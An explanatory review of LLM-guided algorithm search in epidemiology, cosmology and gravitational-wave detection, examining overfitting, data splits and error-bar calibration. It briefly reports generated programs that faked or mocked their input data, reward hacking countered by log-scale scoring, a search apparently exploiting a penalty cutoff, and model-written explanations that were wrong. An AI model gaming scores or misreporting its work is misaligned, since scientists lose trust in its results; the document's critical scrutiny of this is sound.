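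The leading combination is at least sensible. It combines a program that estimates how many people each infected person goes on to infect and projects the epidemic forward with one that looks up what happened at the same time of year in the past. The hybrid also ranked second in the six weeks used to select programs, so its April result was not a complete surprise.

Some of the other programs did not use the data their names suggested. Deep Research had proposed a method that uses genetic data from wastewater, but the resulting program made mock requests for that data. Another program simulated the data on people's behaviour that it was meant to use. Experts who read the code noted this but still rated both programs as following their instructions. A program with invented inputs can still score well if the rest of it forecasts well, so someone has to check where the data come from.

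### Live forecasts in the 2025–26 season

In a live forecast, nobody has the corrected data or knows the outcome. Google Research (2026) reports that a team using ERA began sending weekly forecasts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)'s flu challenge in November 2025. The team later joined the CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes serious lung infections in infants and older people.

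*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the generated models consistently matched or beat the CDC's official ensembles for all three diseases.

The flu result has the strongest independent support because the CDC ran and scored the contest. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that 34 teams submitted 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts to be ranked. The official ensemble came seventh. *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reports that Google's model came first.

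The evidence for COVID-19 and RSV is less independent. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public COVID-19 leaderboard on which Google placed at or near the top, was a consultant on the project and is one of Martinson's co-authors. RSV had no public leaderboard, so Google relied on its own analysis. But the COVID-19 forecasts are public, so other groups can score them. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, includes them in its *Recent scores* (2026).

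The live season largely removes the concern that ERA won only because it had corrected data, but it is a single season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that models' performance varied from season to season and that no type of model was consistently best, although ensembles generally did well. Google's flu entry was an ensemble, so some of its success probably came from averaging several models. A fair test of the search would compare that ensemble with an equally large one made of models written by people.

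A season's average score can also hide failures in the weeks that matter most to hospitals. CDC reports that forecasts got worse when flu trends changed quickly. The official ensemble's 95% intervals missed both the steep rise in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. A hospital choosing between models should look at those weeks separately.

The live project also changed the scoring. Martinson and colleagues found in retrospective experiments that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking. They also added an automated judge to check that each program implements the scientific theory it is meant to use. Such a judge could catch a program that replaces the requested method with something simpler, provided it doesn't overlook the same errors as the first model.

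### How much the tree search adds

A simpler approach is to ask the language model for 1,000 separate programs and keep the best one. Aygün and colleagues compared this with an ERA search of only 128 programs, using five language models. The tasks were single-cell integration, where a higher score is better, and flu forecasting, where a lower score is better. Each figure is the best of three experiments:

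| Language model | Single-cell: best of 1,000 | Single-cell: ERA | Flu: best of 1,000 | Flu: ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, with about an eighth as many programs. The exception was GPT-5 on single-cell data. Aygün and colleagues explain that the model's first attempts were already so good that the search made little difference.

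Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. Repeated experiments typically differed by about 0.01 on single-cell data and about one point on flu, and GPT-5's results varied more than the other models'. GPT-5's loss of 0.007 is therefore close to a tie, as are both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gains. The two Gemini models and Mistral Medium gained clearly on both tasks. All these scores come from the data used to select programs, so they are probably somewhat too high.

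The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the search. On both tasks, GPT-5 without the search scored better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with it. Aygün and colleagues expect the search to become unnecessary for tasks that newer models can solve on the first attempt, but to remain useful for harder ones. The flu forecasting results support the second part of that prediction, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, gained more from the search than any other model.

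Stronger models have appeared since these tests. A scientist deciding whether to set up a tree search could first ask a current model for a few dozen separate programs. If the best of them already match the best known method and the scores have levelled off, a tree search may not be worth setting up.

### Better predictions and scientific discovery

Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive software from making a scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories, causes and mathematical structure. ERA's forecasting programs can predict hospital admissions well without showing why an epidemic grows or what would stop it.

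Aygün and colleagues' work on zebrafish shows how accurate prediction and biological interpretability can conflict. One task was to predict the activity of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain. ERA's best general program outperformed every existing method except at predicting a single time step ahead, where a program from a second search did best. Both programs trained in under two hours on one modest graphics processor, while the best earlier model needed 36 hours on 16 much faster ones. They then asked ERA for a model based on the electrical behaviour of real neurons. This model was easier to interpret biologically but less accurate than the best earlier model, so a search that ranks programs by prediction alone would have discarded it.

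A later study used a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit the researchers knew. ERA's unconstrained search found programs that predicted neural activity through statistical shortcuts. The researchers then constrained the search with the circuit's wiring diagram, which shows which neurons connect but not how they affect one another, and ERA recovered the true mechanism. Google Research reports that the recovered circuits also worked for visual patterns not used in the search. This is good evidence that the right constraints can lead ERA to mechanisms as well as accurate predictions. For a real fish, however, nobody yet has a complete circuit to check the answer against.

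Mathematics offers firmer checks. ERA's task was to improve a standard routine for calculating integrals, using 38 integrals that the routine got wrong but whose exact answers were known. It used half of them to guide its search and produced a program that solved 17 of the other 19 to within 3%.

Google researchers also combined ERA with Gemini Deep Think, a system for mathematical reasoning, to work on cosmic strings. These are hypothetical defects in space left over from the early universe, and physicists had only a partial formula for the gravitational radiation the strings would emit. The score measured how closely each proposed formula matched a precise numerical calculation. The search found six ways to derive an exact solution. Unlike a forecasting program, such a derivation can be checked line by line. But the researchers first had to devise a suitable score, and Aygün and colleagues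 say doing this for an open-ended problem takes expertise, creativity and repeated revision.

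## Starting from an existing algorithm: cosmology and gravitational waves

ERA begins with a task description and often a trivial first program. But many fields already have algorithms that specialists have refined for years, and a search can start from one of those instead. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) did this for three problems in cosmology. In its system, also called MadEvolve, language models repeatedly edit a working program to try to raise its score.

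Four searches made a total of 2,126 edits. They ran on a single workstation and cost hundreds of dollars in model fees. Seven models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, wrote the code. Stronger models were already available when the paper came out in February 2026.

### How MadEvolve changes a program

MadEvolve starts each round by choosing a parent program, favouring high scorers but sometimes picking others. The language model receives the parent's code and scores. For inspiration, it also receives a few other programs, including the best so far, recent high scorers and some that work differently. It edits selected passages about 70% of the time and rewrites the whole program about 30% of the time. MadEvolve then tunes the new program's free parameters (adjustable numbers such as a smoothing length) and scores the result.

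To keep the programs varied, MadEvolve divides them into five groups that evolve separately. Every five rounds, each group passes the top tenth of its programs to a neighbour. A separate archive sorts programs by length, score and how unusual their code is, and keeps the best one of each kind. In several early runs, all five groups still converged on nearly identical programs until Li and colleagues adjusted the settings.

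When the search ends, a language model writes a report that compares the winning algorithm with the starting one, traces the algorithms it was derived from, and suggests physical reasons for the improvement.

### Why tuning comes before scoring

A language model that adds a correction to a program usually has to guess how strong it should be, and a bad guess can make a good idea lose. Suppose that the search ranks programs by mean squared error, and that a new program adds a correction multiplied by a strength c. The error then changes by

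A × (c² − 2 × c × b)

where b is the best strength and A is a positive constant. The correction helps only if c lies between 0 and 2b. If the best strength is 0.3, the correction can reduce the error by 0.09A. But if the model guesses 1, the error rises by 0.4A, and the search will prefer the program without the correction.

At first, MadEvolve tried a few values for each new parameter and froze the best one. Later edits to the code could change which value was best, but the system retuned a frozen parameter only if the language model removed and reintroduced it. The final searches instead used automatic differentiation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, so the system can adjust all the parameters together. This method works only where the code consists of smooth operations, and it is slow. The most complex programs took 25 to 30 minutes to tune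 and score.

The language models also kept adding parameters unless the prompt set a limit. For the first task below, the limit was ten.

### Reconstructing the early matter distribution

Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Cosmologists use that distance as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded, but gravity has since moved matter around, which blurs the ruler. Reconstruction algorithms estimate those movements and reverse them. The standard algorithm does this in one step, while a stronger one, iterative reconstruction, takes eight steps and works with finer detail each time. Li and colleagues ran one search starting from each algorithm.

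In all three tasks, the score measures how well the program's map matches the true map in a simulation. For patterns of each size, it calculates the correlation

r(k) = P(program, truth) / √(P(program) × P(truth))

and then averages the results. A larger k means a finer pattern, P(program) and P(truth) are the strengths of that pattern in each map, and P(program, truth) is the strength they share. A perfect match gives 1. These are the average correlations on simulations that the search had not used:

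| Task | Starting algorithm | Edits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early matter | Standard reconstruction | 1,165 | 0.752 | 0.924 |
| Early matter | Iterative reconstruction | 386 | 0.933 | 0.959 |
| Lost 21 cm signals | Tidal reconstruction | 342 | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| Hot gas | Lagrangian deep learning | 233 | 0.943 | 0.969 |

The resulting program scored 23% higher than standard reconstruction but still below iterative reconstruction, which people had designed years earlier. It was also slower, taking 76 seconds per run against 33. The language models never proposed the iterative method, although it is well known. Anyone using such a system should therefore start from the best existing algorithm, and readers should check whether a reported gain is over the best method or just a common one.

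The program developed from standard reconstruction adds more accurate corrections for gravity. It also combines several versions of the reconstructed map, with weights that vary by scale, which Li and colleagues say no earlier reconstruction algorithm had done. The program developed from iterative reconstruction adjusts the finer patterns but not the large-scale ones.

An early version of the score gave every scale equal weight, so the search produced programs that lost accuracy on large scales, where the ruler is, in exchange for small gains on fine ones. Li and colleagues fixed this by subtracting ten times the largest drop in any of eight large-scale bands, so a drop of 0.01 in one band lowers the score by 0.1.

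Each search used one simulation, and the test used nine others with different random starting conditions but the same cosmology. The test therefore doesn't measure how the programs would do in a universe with, say, more matter. In a second test, on a finer grid, the program from standard reconstruction still beat its baseline, but the one from iterative reconstruction did worse than its baseline on small scales. Even on the original grid, the iterative program's point-by-point correlation with the true map fell from 0.660 to 0.639, probably because that measure includes fine detail that the score left out.

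### Recovering 21 cm signals

Radio telescopes can map matter by detecting the radio waves that neutral hydrogen emits at a wavelength of 21 cm. Our galaxy and other sources are far brighter than the hydrogen at the observed wavelengths. Their emission varies smoothly with frequency, so astronomers can filter it out, but the filter also removes the broadest hydrogen patterns along the line of sight. Tidal reconstruction infers these missing patterns from how their gravity has stretched smaller structures.

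The baseline smooths the map equally in all directions. The winning program uses this filter instead:

exp(−k²R²/2) × [1 − exp(−k∥²/(2q²))]

k∥ is the part of k along the line of sight, and R and q are tuned parameters. The first factor reduces fine noise, and the second suppresses the patterns that foregrounds contaminate most. The program also weights stretching along and across the line of sight separately, and limits the influence of very dense regions. It has nine parameters and appeared after only 52 rounds. Later programs with up to 64 parameters reached just 0.973.

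The nine test simulations used the same simplified foreground model as the search, so they don't show whether the filter suits real foregrounds. The score also mixes patterns that foreground removal almost erased with others it only weakened. In this model, removal leaves about 4% of a pattern's amplitude at k∥ = 0.02 but about half at 0.08, and the score covers values up to 0.08. A weakened pattern can still correlate well with the truth if it stands out from the noise. Judging how much the program recovered therefore requires comparing its 0.971 with the same average for the unprocessed map, as well as with the baseline.

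### Modelling hot gas

Hot gas in galaxy clusters slightly changes the light left over from the early universe. The size of the effect depends on electron density multiplied by electron temperature. Full gas simulations can take thousands of processor-hours, so cosmologists try to predict the effect from simulations of gravity alone, which need less computation. The baseline method, Lagrangian deep learning, has only 18 parameters. It shifts simulated dark-matter particles in three steps and then converts their density into a gas signal.

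The search replaced the conversion formula with a product of a density term and a temperature term. On six held-out simulations, the average prediction error fell by 63%. The correlation was 0.969 on those simulations, compared with 0.979 on the four used to select programs. Li and colleagues report a starting correlation of 0.943 in both cases, so more than a quarter of the improvement in correlation seen during selection did not carry over to the held-out simulations.

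The baseline was also weaker than the published method, because Li and colleagues left out its step of training density and temperature separately. The search may therefore have partly rediscovered what that method already did. The correlation also ignores overall amplitude, so a prediction can score high with the wrong amplitude. Averaged over all scales, the winner got the amplitude of the gas patterns wrong by 90%, much better than the baseline's 222%, but a cosmologist who needs the amplitude could not use it as it stands.

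### Searching for gravitational-wave detectors

Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, which the two LIGO detectors in the United States record as faint signals in much stronger noise. In *Automated Algorithmic Discovery for Scientific Computing through LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search*, Wang and Zeng (2025) searched for better ways to find those signals. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the programs, and DeepSeek-R1 commented on the strengths and weaknesses of earlier ones. Unlike MadEvolve's second search, theirs started from a deliberately simple program, which evens out the noise and reports moments of unusually high power.

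Their score reflects how far away a program can detect a merger while raising between 4 and 1,000 false alarms a month. They used seven days of real LIGO noise with simulated signals added. The starting program scored 926 and the winner 5,241. The best existing method, a neural network called Sage, scored 4,359. PyCBC, which compares the data with predicted waveforms, scored 4,070.

At the strictest false-alarm rate, the winner's range was 23% greater than Sage's. The number of detectable mergers grows with the cube of the range, so a program with that range would find nearly twice as many as Sage. Such a large gain over methods that specialists have worked on for years needs strong evidence.

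The search depended heavily on luck. Only one of five runs beat Sage, and the others reached about 3,500, 2,500, 1,100 and 900. When Wang and Zeng repeated the successful run's final edit 100 times, the resulting programs averaged only 3,275. Yet on the project's web page, *Evo-MCTS*, they promise a state-of-the-art algorithm after "a few iterations".

They tested the programs on another 1.18 days of data. Across 877 programs, scores on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.84, so programs that did well in the search generally did well in the test. But the test was too short to check the strictest false-alarm rates. One false alarm in 1.18 days corresponds to about 25 a month, while the score includes rates as low as four a month. Astronomers normally require false alarms to be much rarer than that before they announce a detection.

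Both datasets combined real noise with artificial signals. A natural next test would be whether the program finds the mergers that LIGO has already detected. Wang and Zeng say they are demonstrating a search method, not offering a detector ready for use.

### Detecting unusual lensing maps

CMBEvolve, which searched for ways to spot unusual weak-lensing maps, is closer to ERA because it starts from a task. Xu and Borrett gave it separate steps for proposing ideas, writing code and altering code. Each program's score also counts towards the idea behind it, so the search can return to ideas that have produced good programs.

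Xu and Borrett published a graph of the rising score in May 2026 but reported no baseline or results on held-out maps. Held-out maps matter especially here because a map can be unusual in many ways. Their unusual maps came from simulations whose parameter distributions differed from the training set's. A search that repeatedly scores programs on one kind of unusual map may produce a detector that works only on that kind. The best test would use a kind of unusual map that the search hadn't used.

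### Are short, readable algorithms safer?

Li and colleagues argue that short algorithms are often preferable to large neural networks because they have few parameters, generalize well and can be inspected. Their results give some support to the claim that they generalize well. The program from standard reconstruction scored 0.924 both on the simulation used in the search and on the nine others, so it shows no sign of overfitting. But the program from iterative reconstruction lost its advantage at small scales when the grid changed, and neither test included a neural network for comparison. A parameter count also doesn't reflect how many programs were tried during the search, and a program with ten parameters may be the best of a thousand candidates.

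Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, gives reasons to doubt that a model's size alone determines how well it generalizes. Researchers can help a neural network generalize by building in physical symmetries and conservation laws. A high-order polynomial can fit every training point but swing wildly between them, even though its formula is easy to read.

A clearer benefit of readability is that outsiders can look for mistakes. Wang and Zeng print their winning program in full, and several parts of it are worth investigating.

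One surprising feature of the program, given that it beats PyCBC, is how it recognises a signal. At each moment, it checks whether the waves at the two detectors are at matching points in their cycles. It doesn't directly use the signal's strength at that moment, or correct for the delay of up to ten milliseconds between the two sites, which shifts the waves' relative position by a different amount at each frequency.

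Another flaw is in the timing tolerance reported with each event, which sets how far the event can be from a true signal and still count as a detection. The tolerance should be in seconds, but the program calculates it from the local spread of its detection statistic, with a minimum of 0.01 and no maximum. The test data contained a signal about every 27 seconds, so with a tolerance of ten seconds, the fixed value in the starting program, most events at random times would match one. Wang and Zeng's problem statement includes a limit of 0.2 seconds. If the scoring software enforced that limit for the main result, the flaw did no harm.

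An earlier program from the same run had a suspiciously constant range of 1,932 megaparsecs at all four false-alarm rates listed, from 4.3 to 1,000 a month. Every established method in the comparison lost range as the false-alarm limit tightened. The winning program scales its statistic by medians over a whole stretch of data, so adding many signals could shift the values of all events there, including those caused by noise. If the earlier program scaled its statistic the same way, that might explain its constant range. Adding only a few signals at a time would test this.

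A reader can find such problems in code but not in a neural network's weights. Someone still has to run the program to find out how much they affected the score. Reading the code also can't show how a method will respond to unfamiliar noise, and checking whether its error bars are the right size requires calibration tests.

Short code can also be hard to understand. Li and colleagues describe their evolved algorithms as a patchwork of ideas, and they found the program evolved from iterative reconstruction difficult to interpret in detail. In the gas program, according to MadEvolve's report, the search reused parameters meant for moving particles to control the gas physics, so a reader who trusted the original labels would misunderstand what those parameters do.

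### Has anyone checked the agent's explanation?

Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote MadEvolve's reports and was instructed to suggest physical reasons for the changes. Nothing in the system tests whether those reasons are correct, so Li and colleagues compared the reports with the code. At least one explanation was wrong.

The report on the program that started from standard reconstruction says the program smooths differently along the line of sight to correct for redshift-space distortions, which are errors in galaxies' apparent distances caused by their own motion. But the simulations didn't contain these distortions. After tuning, the smoothing was nearly the same in every direction, and removing the feature made no significant difference on the test simulations. The 21 cm report gives the same mistaken reason for one parameter.

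Other explanations are plausible but incomplete. The program from iterative reconstruction makes no changes below k = 0.21. According to its report, this protects large-scale patterns that the original algorithm already recovers well. Li and colleagues find this explanation reasonable, but the published prompt for early-matter reconstruction penalises losses only up to k = 0.2, so the cutoff may simply be a way to avoid the penalty. For the gas program, Li and colleagues confirmed that the code multiplies density by temperature, but did not investigate whether its temperature model makes physical sense.

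The gravitational-wave program contains a simpler error. A comment in the code describes its scales as "octave-spaced", which would mean that each is double the last, but the code uses the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Wang and Zeng repeat the mistaken description in their account of the algorithm.

A better way to check an explanation is to remove the part in question and score the program again, as Aygün and colleagues did with ERA's single-cell program. Wang and Zeng instead compared programs that used a technique with similar ones that did not. This is weaker evidence because the search accumulates improvements, so programs with a late addition tend to be better in other ways too. After removing a part, researchers should also retune the remaining parameters before scoring. Otherwise the score may fall only because those parameters were set to work with the removed part.

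## Testing the winning method on data the search has not seen

The highest score in a long search is usually too high, because picking it favours candidates that were lucky with the data used for scoring. Suppose that 1,000 candidate methods are equally good, and that luck shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of them will look 0.032 better than it is. This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates:

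| Equally good candidates | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 |

The excess is also proportional to the size of the luck, so halving it takes about four times as much scoring data.

Luck inflates the winner's score less when the candidates really differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 1,000 scores will be about 0.10 above average, and only about 0.01 of that will be luck.

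But an agent usually edits a good program and keeps the edits that raise the score, rather than choosing from a fixed list, so small amounts of luck can add up. If 100 edits make no real difference but each happens to raise or lower the score by 0.001, keeping the 50 or so that raise it adds about 0.05. On new data, those edits are as likely to hurt as to help, and the gain disappears.

### Three sets of data

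A search therefore needs three separate sets of data. The agent's programs run on the search data hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers use the selection data to choose among a few finalists, such as the best program from each of several searches. They should use the final test data only once, to get the score they publish, after they have stopped changing the code and all its settings.

The data used to choose among finalists can't also serve as the final test, because that choice also favours methods that scored well by luck. If five finalists are equally good and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 0.01, the winner's score on the selection data will be about 0.012 too high on average. Aygün and colleagues kept three separate sets of data in their single-cell work, but they ran 87 methods on the final one, so the best score may again be slightly too high.

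If the method does badly on the final test, the researchers can fix it and try again, but they need a new test set because the old one has now helped to shape the method. Making a new set is easy when simulations take little computing time, but in the weak-lensing challenge each simulation took about 20,000 processor-hours.

### How the Cmbagent team reached the top of the public leaderboard

Besides the training maps of 101 simulated universes, Dai and colleagues supplied 4,000 maps without the true values of Ωm and S8 for a public leaderboard. Entrants submitted estimates, saw their scores, improved their methods and submitted again. The team using Cmbagent took the first ten places among 1,759 entries.

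Dai and colleagues list who proposed each of the team's main steps:

| Proposed by | Network | Inference | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cmbagent, planning a series of tasks | Large networks | Sampling | about 10.5 |
| Cmbagent, answering a single prompt | Small networks | Sampling | 11.02 |
| GPT-5 | The same small networks | Grid | 11.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ten small networks of another design | Grid | 11.72 |
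| Humans | The same ten, plus hand-designed image statistics | Grid | 11.73 |

Credit for the gains is less clear than the table suggests. After each step, the humans updated the prompts with what they had learned, and they also asked for small networks. The Gemini step changed the network but also added flipped and rotated copies of the maps to the training data. Allys and colleagues conclude in their slides that such copies mattered more than the network's design, so the 0.30 gained at that step can't be credited to the new design alone.

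In December 2025, Allys and colleagues called their approach "fully agent-driven" in the title of a workshop abstract, although the abstract itself mentions a human in the loop. The title of the 2026 paper drops "fully".

### New maps, then new universes

The final rankings used two held-out sets of maps: holdout A, from the 101 training universes, and holdout B, from ten new ones.

The Cmbagent entry scored 11.703 on A, about 0.03 less than on the public leaderboard. A difference that small could easily be chance. Even if a method's error bars are exactly right, its score varies from map to map by at least two points, so an average over 4,000 maps has a standard error of at least 2/√4,000, or about 0.03. The team had evidently not overfitted to the particular maps on the public leaderboard.

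Cmbagent did less well on the new universes in B. Dai and colleagues do not list its score there, but they also ranked the entries by the average of A and B, and Cmbagent missed the top three. Third place had an average of 11.285, so Cmbagent's score on B can't have been more than about 10.867.

| Entrant | Familiar universes (A) | New universes (B) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cmbagent | 11.703 | at most 10.867 | at least 0.84 |
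| Transatlantic Dream Team | 11.654 | 10.988 | 0.67 |
| Shubhojit Naskar | 11.599 | 11.361 | 0.24 |
| THUML | 11.519 | 11.051 | 0.47 |
| Andy Zhang | 11.416 | 10.872 | 0.54 |

The grid, the new networks, the rotated maps and the image statistics together raised Cmbagent's public score from 11.02 to 11.73. Its score fell by more than that between A and B.

Part of the fall may come from the ten universes, because some allow more precise estimates than others. But that should affect all the entrants in much the same way, and Cmbagent's score fell by at least 0.6 more than that of another entrant, Naskar. *Cosmological Parameter Estimation via Parameter-Efficient DenseNet and Tunable Loss Function* (Naskar, 2025) reports third place on the public leaderboard, with a score of 11.61. The same entry then came first on B and on the average.

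### Splitting the data by universe

Dai and colleagues trace the Cmbagent result to how the team divided its data. The organisers' starter kit recommended splitting each universe's 256 maps between training and validation (checking a network on maps it has not trained on). The team used an 80/20 split, putting about 205 maps of each universe into training and about 51 into validation. The validation maps therefore all came from universes that were also in the training data. The team also did not realise that the public leaderboard used the same 101 universes, so a good public score seemed to confirm the validation results.

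A network trained this way can learn that the answer is always one of 101 pairs of values and improve its score by moving its estimates towards the nearest pair. This works on the public leaderboard and holdout A, where the true values are always one of those pairs, but it fails on holdout B. It would also fail on the real universe, whose values almost certainly match none of the 101 pairs.

GPT-5's grid may have made this worse, because the final estimate is an average of the grid's points, weighted by how well each one fits the map. Allys and colleagues describe a "known parameter grid" in the abstract of their 2026 paper. If its points were the 101 training universes, the method had the possible answers built in, and part of the 0.40 gained at that step came from them. Running the sampling version and the grid version on holdout B would settle this, but Dai and colleagues do not report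 doing so.

People made the same mistake without agents. *Inferring Cosmological Parameters with CNN K-Fold Ensembling* (Zhang, 2025) describes dividing each universe's 256 maps into five parts so that every part contained maps from all the universes. That entry's score fell by 0.54 on new universes. Dai and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they could have warned entrants about the overlap.

Small networks alone did not ensure good generalisation. Naskar says the winning entry generalised well partly because its networks were small, at about 472,000 parameters each. Cmbagent's networks were similar in size, at roughly 430,000 and 730,000 parameters, but its entry's performance fell far more on unseen data.

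Setting aside whole universes is a safer way to validate. A team could divide the 101 universes into five groups of about 20, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been used for testing. The average of the five results estimates how well the method will do on a universe it has never seen. This average may slightly understate its performance, because each network trains on only about 81 universes instead of all 101. When a test universe lies at the edge of the parameter range, the network also has to extrapolate, so those universes are worth scoring separately.

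The groups differ in other fields, but the data should still be split by whatever will be new when someone uses the method. A method for reading scans will be used on new patients, so all of one patient's scans belong on the same side of the split. For a flu forecast, the natural group is a season. Cells from one donor resemble one another, so a biologist who plans to analyse new donors should set aside whole donors.

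An agent can't detect a bad split from its score, since the score comes from that split. Someone has to choose the groups before the search starts and put them into the scoring program. Telling the agent what will be new in the final test also helps it propose suitable methods.

### How much ten universes can show

Holdout B has 4,020 maps but only ten universes, and maps of one universe tend to be easy or hard together. The number of independent maps that would be equally informative is

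4,020 / (1 + 401 × ρ)

where 401 is one less than the number of maps per universe, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between universes. If ρ is only 1%, the 4,020 maps are worth about 800 independent ones. If ρ is 10%, they are worth about 100.

Dai and colleagues checked whether their rankings depended on chance by drawing 10,000 random samples of 4,000 predictions from each entrant's results. The rankings were stable. But the team sampled individual maps, so nearly every sample contained all ten universes in about the same proportions. The check therefore estimates how much the ranking could change with other maps of these ten universes, and understates how much it could change with ten different universes. Sampling whole universes at random would have included that uncertainty.

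Dai and colleagues were properly cautious in giving second place to all five entries that scored between 10.988 and 11.051 on B. Naskar's lead of 0.31 over the next entry is much larger than the gaps within that group, so it's more likely to be real.

Dai and colleagues have simulated 82 more universes that do not appear in the training data, and plan to release the maps after the challenge's second phase. This larger test should make the uncertainty from the choice of universes almost three times smaller. It would be worth running Cmbagent's entry on the new maps, both as submitted and after retraining with whole universes set aside.

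### An early account of the win

In January 2026, before Dai and colleagues published these results, cosmologists preparing for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's sky survey used the competition as an example of what agents can do. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team using Cmbagent won and that experts in weak lensing and machine learning came second without AI assistance. The paper adds that the winners were not lensing specialists, but overtook the experts within weeks and kept the lead to the end.

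This account fits the public leaderboard and holdout A, where Cmbagent beat the Transatlantic Dream Team by 0.05. It leaves out holdout B, where the Dream Team scored at least 0.12 more than Cmbagent, and the combined ranking, where the Dream Team came second and Cmbagent missed the top three. The January paper does not mention the new universes. The results were already available in Zhang's slides for the December 2025 workshop, which give Cmbagent's scores on both holdouts and their average. Boris Bolliet, an adviser to the Cmbagent team, helped to draft the part of the January paper that describes the win. François Lanusse, who led the Dream Team, is also an author of the paper.

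Other accounts were just as selective. Bolliet's keynote slides in *Agents for Scientific Discovery* show the public leaderboard and the first of the final leaderboards, and list the result alongside AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The Kavli Institute for Cosmology in Cambridge reported a first-place award and said the team had outperformed many experts. It also named the other winners, though, and said that human decisions had steered Cmbagent.

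The evidence supports the narrower claim that, with frequent human guidance, agents using 2025 models helped a mostly student team match experts at estimating parameters for universes like those in the training set. On universes unlike those, the experts and at least one person working alone did better than the team.

The January paper also says that agents lower the barrier to complex methods, which is probably true. The risk is that a newcomer to a field may not notice when a recommended data split is unsuitable, and the agents in the competition didn't point this out.

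### Checking the error bars

A good average score doesn't guarantee that a method's error bars are the right size, so researchers also check coverage. In 1,000 independent simulated datasets, one-standard-deviation intervals should contain the truth 683 times on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.683 × 0.317) ≈ 15

A count of 670 is unremarkable, but 610 is about five standard deviations too low, which is a clear failure. If the errors are bell-shaped, a count of 610 means the error bars are about 14% too narrow.

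In the weak-lensing challenge, the entrants with published figures came close to the target:

| Entrant | Coverage, familiar universes | Coverage, new universes |
|---|---|---|
| Cmbagent | 70.0% | not published |
| Transatlantic Dream Team | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| Shubhojit Naskar | 65.8% | 66.2% |
| Andy Zhang | 69.5% | 67.8% |

With the 6,000 maps in holdout A, chance alone would move one parameter's coverage by about 0.6 percentage points. The Transatlantic Dream Team's error bars were therefore too wide on the familiar universes and Naskar's were too narrow, but only by about 5%, which would rarely matter in practice. A large test can detect errors too small to worry about, so it's more useful to measure how far off the error bars are than to test whether they are exactly right.

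Error bars of the wrong size are often easy to fix by rescaling. Zhang lists a final step that scales the error bars by 1.2. Without it, coverage on the familiar universes would have been about 61%. The factor still worked on the new universes, but it may not work on data that differ more from the data used to choose it.

Coverage didn't reveal the problem with the new universes. Zhang's coverage fell by less than two percentage points while the score fell by 0.54, and Naskar's coverage rose slightly even though the score fell. Coverage shows whether the error bars match the errors, but it is a poor guide to how large the errors are. An early public leaderboard on FAIR Universe's *WeakLensing Uncertainty Challenge* page lists an entry labelled "dummy submission" with coverage of 67.7%, almost exactly right, and a score of about −3,796.

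A sister competition shows why researchers should report the width of the intervals as well. Entrants had to estimate how much Higgs boson signal was present in simulated particle collisions, with a 68.27% interval. According to *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (2025), the score rewarded narrow intervals and penalised coverage that was too high or too low. FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* page gives the final results:

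| Team | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 66.8% | 0.46 |
| IBRAHIME | 67.0% | 0.50 |
| HZUME | 66.6% | 0.81 |

The three teams had nearly the same coverage, but HZUME's intervals were 77% wider than HEPHY's. HEPHY had led IBRAHIME on the public leaderboard, 0.878 to 0.823. The organisers then scored both on new data, could not rank one above the other, and declared a tie.

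An average can also hide errors that cancel out. A method whose intervals contain the truth 80% of the time in some universes and 56% in others could still have 68% coverage overall. Researchers should therefore calculate coverage separately for different ranges of the true value and of each nuisance parameter.

The coverage of 68% intervals also doesn't measure how far off the misses are. If 2% of a method's Ωm estimates start to miss by five error bars, coverage for Ωm falls by only 1.4 points, but the lensing score falls by about 0.5. The problem would show up in the coverage of 95% intervals and in the average squared error (in units of the error bar), which should be close to 1.

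### Checking the whole posterior

Coverage tests one interval at a time. A method that returns a full posterior should also go through simulation-based calibration, which tests the whole distribution:

1. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate a dataset with it.
2. Run the inference procedure on that dataset and draw 99 samples from the posterior.
3. Count how many of the 99 samples are smaller than the true value.
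4. Repeat this for 1,000 datasets and plot the counts.

If the posterior is right, the true value for any given dataset has the same distribution as the 99 posterior samples. It is equally likely to fall anywhere in their order, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. With the counts sorted into 20 equal bins, each bin should hold about 50 of the 1,000 datasets, give or take 7.

The shape of the plot helps diagnose a fault. When posteriors are too narrow, the true value often lies above or below nearly all the samples, so the plot is high at both ends. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the estimates are consistently too high, low counts are too common and the plot slopes downwards.

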